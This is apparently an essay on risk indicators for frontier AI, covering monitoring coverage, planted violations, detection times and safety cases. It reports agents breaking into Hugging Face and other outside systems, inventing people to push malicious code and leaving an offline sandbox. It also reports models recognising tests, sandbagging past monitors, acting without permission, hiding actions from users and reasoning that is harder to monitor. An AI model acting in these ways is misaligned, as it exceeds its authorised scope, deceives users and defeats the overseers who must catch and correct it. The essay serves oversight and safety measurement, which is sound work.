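Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI model might learn to do something similar without anybody intending it. Training rewards a model for behaving well in situations its developers can check, which may teach it to recognise those situations. Researchers found in 2025 that leading language models could often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it, and most models probably behave much the same in both settings. But 3 billion test runs without a failure would show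 only that failures are rare in situations the model treats like tests.

A developer can compare records of real use with test results and investigate any difference. These records are less useful for a model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to do serious harm. Such an opportunity might not appear in the records until the model had already taken it.

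## What could AI developers measure instead?

AI developers can count the actions their agents take without permission, check whether their safeguards work, and test how much damage a model could do if the safeguards failed. None of these measurements can establish a useful upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody knows how often a smaller event would lead to one. They can still give an executive a reason to act. Measurements of safeguards are probably the most dependable, because a developer can check them by attacking its own safeguards.

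| Group | Indicator | Definition | Exposure | Resistance to distortion | Link to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Unauthorised agent actions | Partly a matter of judgement | Agent runs or tasks | Low if the developer alone decides what counts | Plausible, but of unknown size |
| Events | Time to detection | Clear once staff have dated the first action | Detected events only | Moderate | Plausible, since delay gives harm time to spread |
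| Safeguards | Share of agent activity monitored | Clear if it includes training and tests | All agent activity | Low if the developer can leave activity out | Indirect |
| Safeguards | Overdue fixes | Clear | Known faults | Low, because staff can extend deadlines | Weak |
| Safeguards | Failed containment tests | Clear | Tests carried out | Depends on who designs the tests | Fairly direct |
| Capability | Test results that trigger safeguards | Clear for the score, less so for the threshold | None needed | Depends on the testers' effort and the model's | Shows what is possible, not what is likely |

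### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, such as how often it stops people from misusing the model. The developer pairs each risk threshold with a control threshold. If a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the control threshold, and if they cannot, the developer must stop development until they do.

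In their invented example, a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking challenges needs a specified level of security, so that the chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. That 1% is the risk tolerance, the most risk the developer will accept. If the chance without safeguards were 20% a year, the safeguards would have to prevent 95% of the risk. If the next model raised the 20% to 50%, they would have to prevent 98%. A developer using this method must improve its safeguards as its models improve, which a fixed target would not require.

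It is hard to find the 20%. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate each step of a scenario, but accept that linking test scores to harm in this way is still hard. If the experts disagree by a factor of 1,000, the thresholds will look far more precise than they are. Setting thresholds in advance is still worthwhile because it makes it harder for a developer to relax them after a disappointing result. Campos and colleagues also suggest counting the interactions each month in which a user gets past a model's safeguards, but this indicator should be a rate.

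Developers have adopted little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the policies of 12 developers, eight of which scored 10% or less on quantitative risk indicators. One developer scored 6% on control indicators even though it already rated each risk out of 64, both before and after safeguards. It could have set a maximum for the rating after safeguards.

The EU code of practice has a similar requirement. A developer that signs must normally define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least on what its models can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also explain how it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But each developer chooses its own tiers, so two companies could put equally dangerous models in different tiers. Coverage is another weakness. OpenAI applies its framework for the code to released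 models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during internal use.

### Counting unauthorised actions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability and looking for material that would help them pass. An internal research model did most of the hacking. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

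Even counting such events is difficult. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part. A developer could count that as one event or as 700, but a count of 700 would far outnumber the year's other events. Developers should record both the number of runs and the number of separate incidents.

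The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published the figures needed to calculate a rate. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

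The rate is 10 ÷ 122, or 8.2%. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved it. Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 4.5% to 14.4%.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
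| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes independent runs, but one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent runs, the overall interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

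None of these rates applies to ordinary use, such as a customer's agent sorting invoices, because the test conditions were very different. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people.

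Later tests showed that results can depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. AISI built a simulation based on recent attacks of this kind and used it to test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. The change in wording cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%, so a developer could make its figures look 30 times better by rewriting the test.

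Two reasonable indicators can also rank the same models in opposite order. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with each model and counted actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. It flagged 34 such actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated attacks during difficult hacking tests. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. An executive who saw only the coding result would have missed the hacking result, which more closely resembled the July attack.

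The EU code requires developers to submit an initial report of a serious incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if it involves a death, and 15 if it causes other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports will provide useful lagging indicators, but they will probably leave out most precursors, including AISI's ten runs, because nobody suffered serious harm in them.

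### Time to detection, and what happened next

| Incident in 2026 | From first action to detection | From detection to stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | 11 days | One day |
| AISI's hacking exercise, July | Up to three days | About one hour |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 8 July and had finished breaking into Hugging Face by 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, too late to prevent the break-in. It noticed much faster in September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot.

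The time taken to stop an agent needs its own indicator. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the company's most urgent alerts is false. If the September alert was in that class, staff took about two hours too long.

Average detection time is seriously flawed because it leaves out breaches nobody has detected. A developer that searches its old records and finds a breach from three months ago will see its average get worse, even though the search was a good idea. The developer should report old cases separately and say how each one was found.

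OpenAI also had warnings before the July attack. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in its research systems, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, another alert led investigators to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents began the activity that led to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

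An airline would treat these alerts as precursors. A simple rule could be that the second serious alert of the same kind within 30 days goes to the accountable executive, and the work stays paused until somebody has explained both alerts. At OpenAI, this rule would have brought the problem to the executive on 5 July, three days before the agents got out again. He would then have had to decide whether testing could resume, and he might still have allowed it.

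### Are the safeguards in working order?

OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents before the attack. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* says that a second model reviewed each session within 30 minutes, and less than 0.1% of this activity went unmonitored. IT Brief UK reports that over five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of which OpenAI's testers triggered deliberately. It raised no alerts at the highest level in real use.

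Those figures look excellent, but they cover only coding agents. The July attack came from test runs, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that it was not monitoring all training runs and other uses of its models with tools. An indicator can therefore be at 99.9% while danger develops in activity left out of the total. OpenAI has now extended its monitoring to training and tests, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

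A developer could also reach 100% coverage with a monitor that misses most problems, so it needs to measure what the monitor catches. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents* questioned this comparison. The doubt is reasonable because employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a subtle action.

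A better method is to plant violations. Testers give an agent a harmful secondary task, tell it to hide what it is doing and check whether the monitor detects it. If the monitor catches all of 300 planted violations, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of violations like those. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. A sensitive monitor that had access to everything the model did caught nearly all of the sabotage, but the system in daily use sometimes failed to assign the sabotage the priority level that triggers an immediate alert to the security team.

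Containment tests, in which people or models try to break out of a closed environment, are also valuable because each escape reveals a specific weakness. The number of escapes is harder to interpret, because it will rise if the developer hires better testers and fall if it makes the tests less demanding. Outsiders should design some of the tests, and the developer should repeat them with its most capable model, which may get past barriers that stopped earlier ones.

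Counting overdue fixes is the weakest of these ideas. OpenAI repaired the known weaknesses within two days in July, so it might have had no overdue fixes on the day before the agents found another way out. Counting overdue decisions may be more informative. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A developer could count the risks that its managers accepted before the latest model arrived and have not reviewed since. This count takes little work, is easy to define and is fairly hard to manipulate, although managers could still reapprove everything without much thought.

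### Capability thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had put on hold, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It lists the resulting measures, such as encrypting the model's files and testing its behaviour before staff could use it.

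Thresholds have an advantage over event counts because a developer can act on them before anything goes wrong. OpenAI was right to act when it could not rule out the capability, since the first proof might have been an attack. Google DeepMind also tries to act early. Its internal councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold", according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

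However, a threshold shows what a model could do, not how often it does it. It also stops being informative once a model has passed the highest level, because the next model may be far more dangerous and still get the same label. A developer that tests a model half-heartedly will underestimate it, so Campos and colleagues want testers to try as hard as a real attacker would, and want outsiders to check the method. A model may also deliberately underperform. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on tests without getting caught, it could do so even with monitors designed to spot this.

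A new model can also fail in ways that no existing test covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is the developer's own account, but most AI indicators lack such a link between a test and real behaviour.

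### One indicator and a new model

Suppose a developer's staff give its agents 100,000 tasks a week. The developer wants to know how often the agents seriously overstep what they are allowed to do, and describes its indicator like this.

| Item | The developer's choice |
|---|---|
| Definition | Tasks in which an agent takes an action that the user did not authorise, would probably not expect and would strongly object to |
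| Exposure | All tasks in which an agent uses tools, with separate rates for coding, training and tests |
| Calculation | Confirmed events per 10,000 tasks, every week, for each model |
| Source | An automated monitor, with staff outside the research team confirming each event |
| Check on the source | 300 planted violations every quarter |
| Alert level | Three standard deviations above the model's expected rate, or any single event that affects an outside system |
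| Reviewer | The head of monitoring every week, and the accountable executive every month and within a day of an alert |
| Required action | Pause the kind of work involved until staff find the cause. Only the executive may restart it, and must record why |

If the current model behaves as Sol did in OpenAI's simulation, with 73 events in 54,218 tasks, the developer should expect 135 events a week. If the events are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 135, or about 11.6, which puts the alert level at 170 events.

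The developer then switches to a new model that behaves as Astra did, with 34 events in the same number of tasks. It should expect 63 events a week. If nobody changes the alert level, the new model's rate could rise to 2.7 times the expected rate before anyone investigates. An alert level set for the new model would trigger an investigation at 87 events a week.

On the day of the switch, though, the developer has only a simulation to rely on. The developer could start by giving the new model a tenth of the tasks. In the first week it would expect about six events and investigate if there were 14 or more. If the new model were no better than the old one, the chance of an alert would be slightly under 50% in that week and about 97% over four weeks, using the combined total. The developer therefore needs roughly a month of limited use before it can trust the lower rate, but in 2026 some developers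 were releasing new models every few weeks.

The monitor may also work less well on the new model. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's. If a monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious actions but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have taken serious actions at the same rate. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely, because many of these actions are visible without the reasoning, but a smaller drop could explain part of the improvement. The developer should repeat its planted violations with every new model before comparing rates.

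The total can also hide changes in individual categories. In OpenAI's simulation, flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common with Astra while the overall number fell. That category is worth charting separately because an agent with stolen credentials can reach systems that its developer never meant it to use.

If a new model is worse than the old one, the developer should keep the old alert level unless the accountable executive signs off on a higher one. Similarly, an airline should not relax its alert levels automatically after a bad year.

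### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for describing its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had continued projects without asking permission and had not always disclosed what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

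This is the clearest public example of test results changing a major decision at an AI developer. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, but dropped the launch a day before its annual developer conference. An executive's safety review should be able to lead to decisions like this, even when they are commercially costly.

It is less clear that OpenAI was following a rule, because it did not publish the scores or the level the model had to reach. If it had decided in advance that a new model must do no worse than the last one on these tests, that was an alert level, and it should work the same way next time. If senior staff looked at the results and felt uneasy, they may have made the right decision, but they could make a different one when a competitor is about to launch. They may also have worried that releasing another agent would look reckless, because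 three days earlier OpenAI had reported the September training incident and paused much of its work on its most capable models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it knew that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It argued that the model was better behaved overall, and it added more monitoring. It also promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that a model behaves well. It did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot check whether a later model has crossed it.

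Jain also said that OpenAI wanted the model to be less "lazy" when a task became difficult, but that a more persistent agent is more likely to ignore a restriction that gets in its way. A developer that tracked only completed tasks would have seen an improvement. Developers should review task completion and unauthorised actions together, much as an airline might review unstable approaches alongside long landings.

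### Should safety cases replace indicators?

Safety-critical industries used safety cases before anyone proposed them for AI, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough. For catastrophic risk, the argument for using safety cases instead of indicators is fairly strong, because a good argument can sometimes show that a catastrophe is unlikely, while a count of small events cannot. For example, if a model cannot plan an attack even with help from experts, a developer can conclude that it will not carry one out alone without collecting ten years of data.

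Developers can no longer make that argument as models improve. They then have to argue that their safeguards would stop a dangerous model, or that the model would not try to cause harm. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no method could yet give strong assurance of this kind for language models. OpenAI's findings about Astra's reasoning suggest that one source of evidence has since weakened.

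A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The people who wrote the safety case set out to document the aircraft's safety when they should have looked for dangers. An AI developer that needs a finished safety case before it can continue an expensive training run would be tempted to do the same.

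Even a good safety case relies on claims that can become false. Before July 2026, OpenAI would probably have argued that its test environment kept agents off the internet. The argument would have looked sound on paper, and it was the alerts from the test environment that gave staff a reason to doubt it. A safety case therefore needs indicators, and each important claim should have a result that suspends it. For a training run in which agents are supposed to work offline, the developer might write:

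| Claim | Indicator | Result that stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | Containment tests and network records | Any confirmed connection |
| The monitor will notice if they do | Planted violations caught, and time to detection | More than 1% missed, or more than 30 minutes |
| Staff will stop an agent before it does serious damage | Time from alert to stop | More than 30 minutes |

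The safety case makes the indicators more useful in return, because it shows why a number matters. A delay of 2.5 hours means little by itself, but it is a clear failure if the developer assumed 30 minutes in its safety case. Under these limits, OpenAI's training run of 20 September would have passed on detection time and failed on the other two claims.
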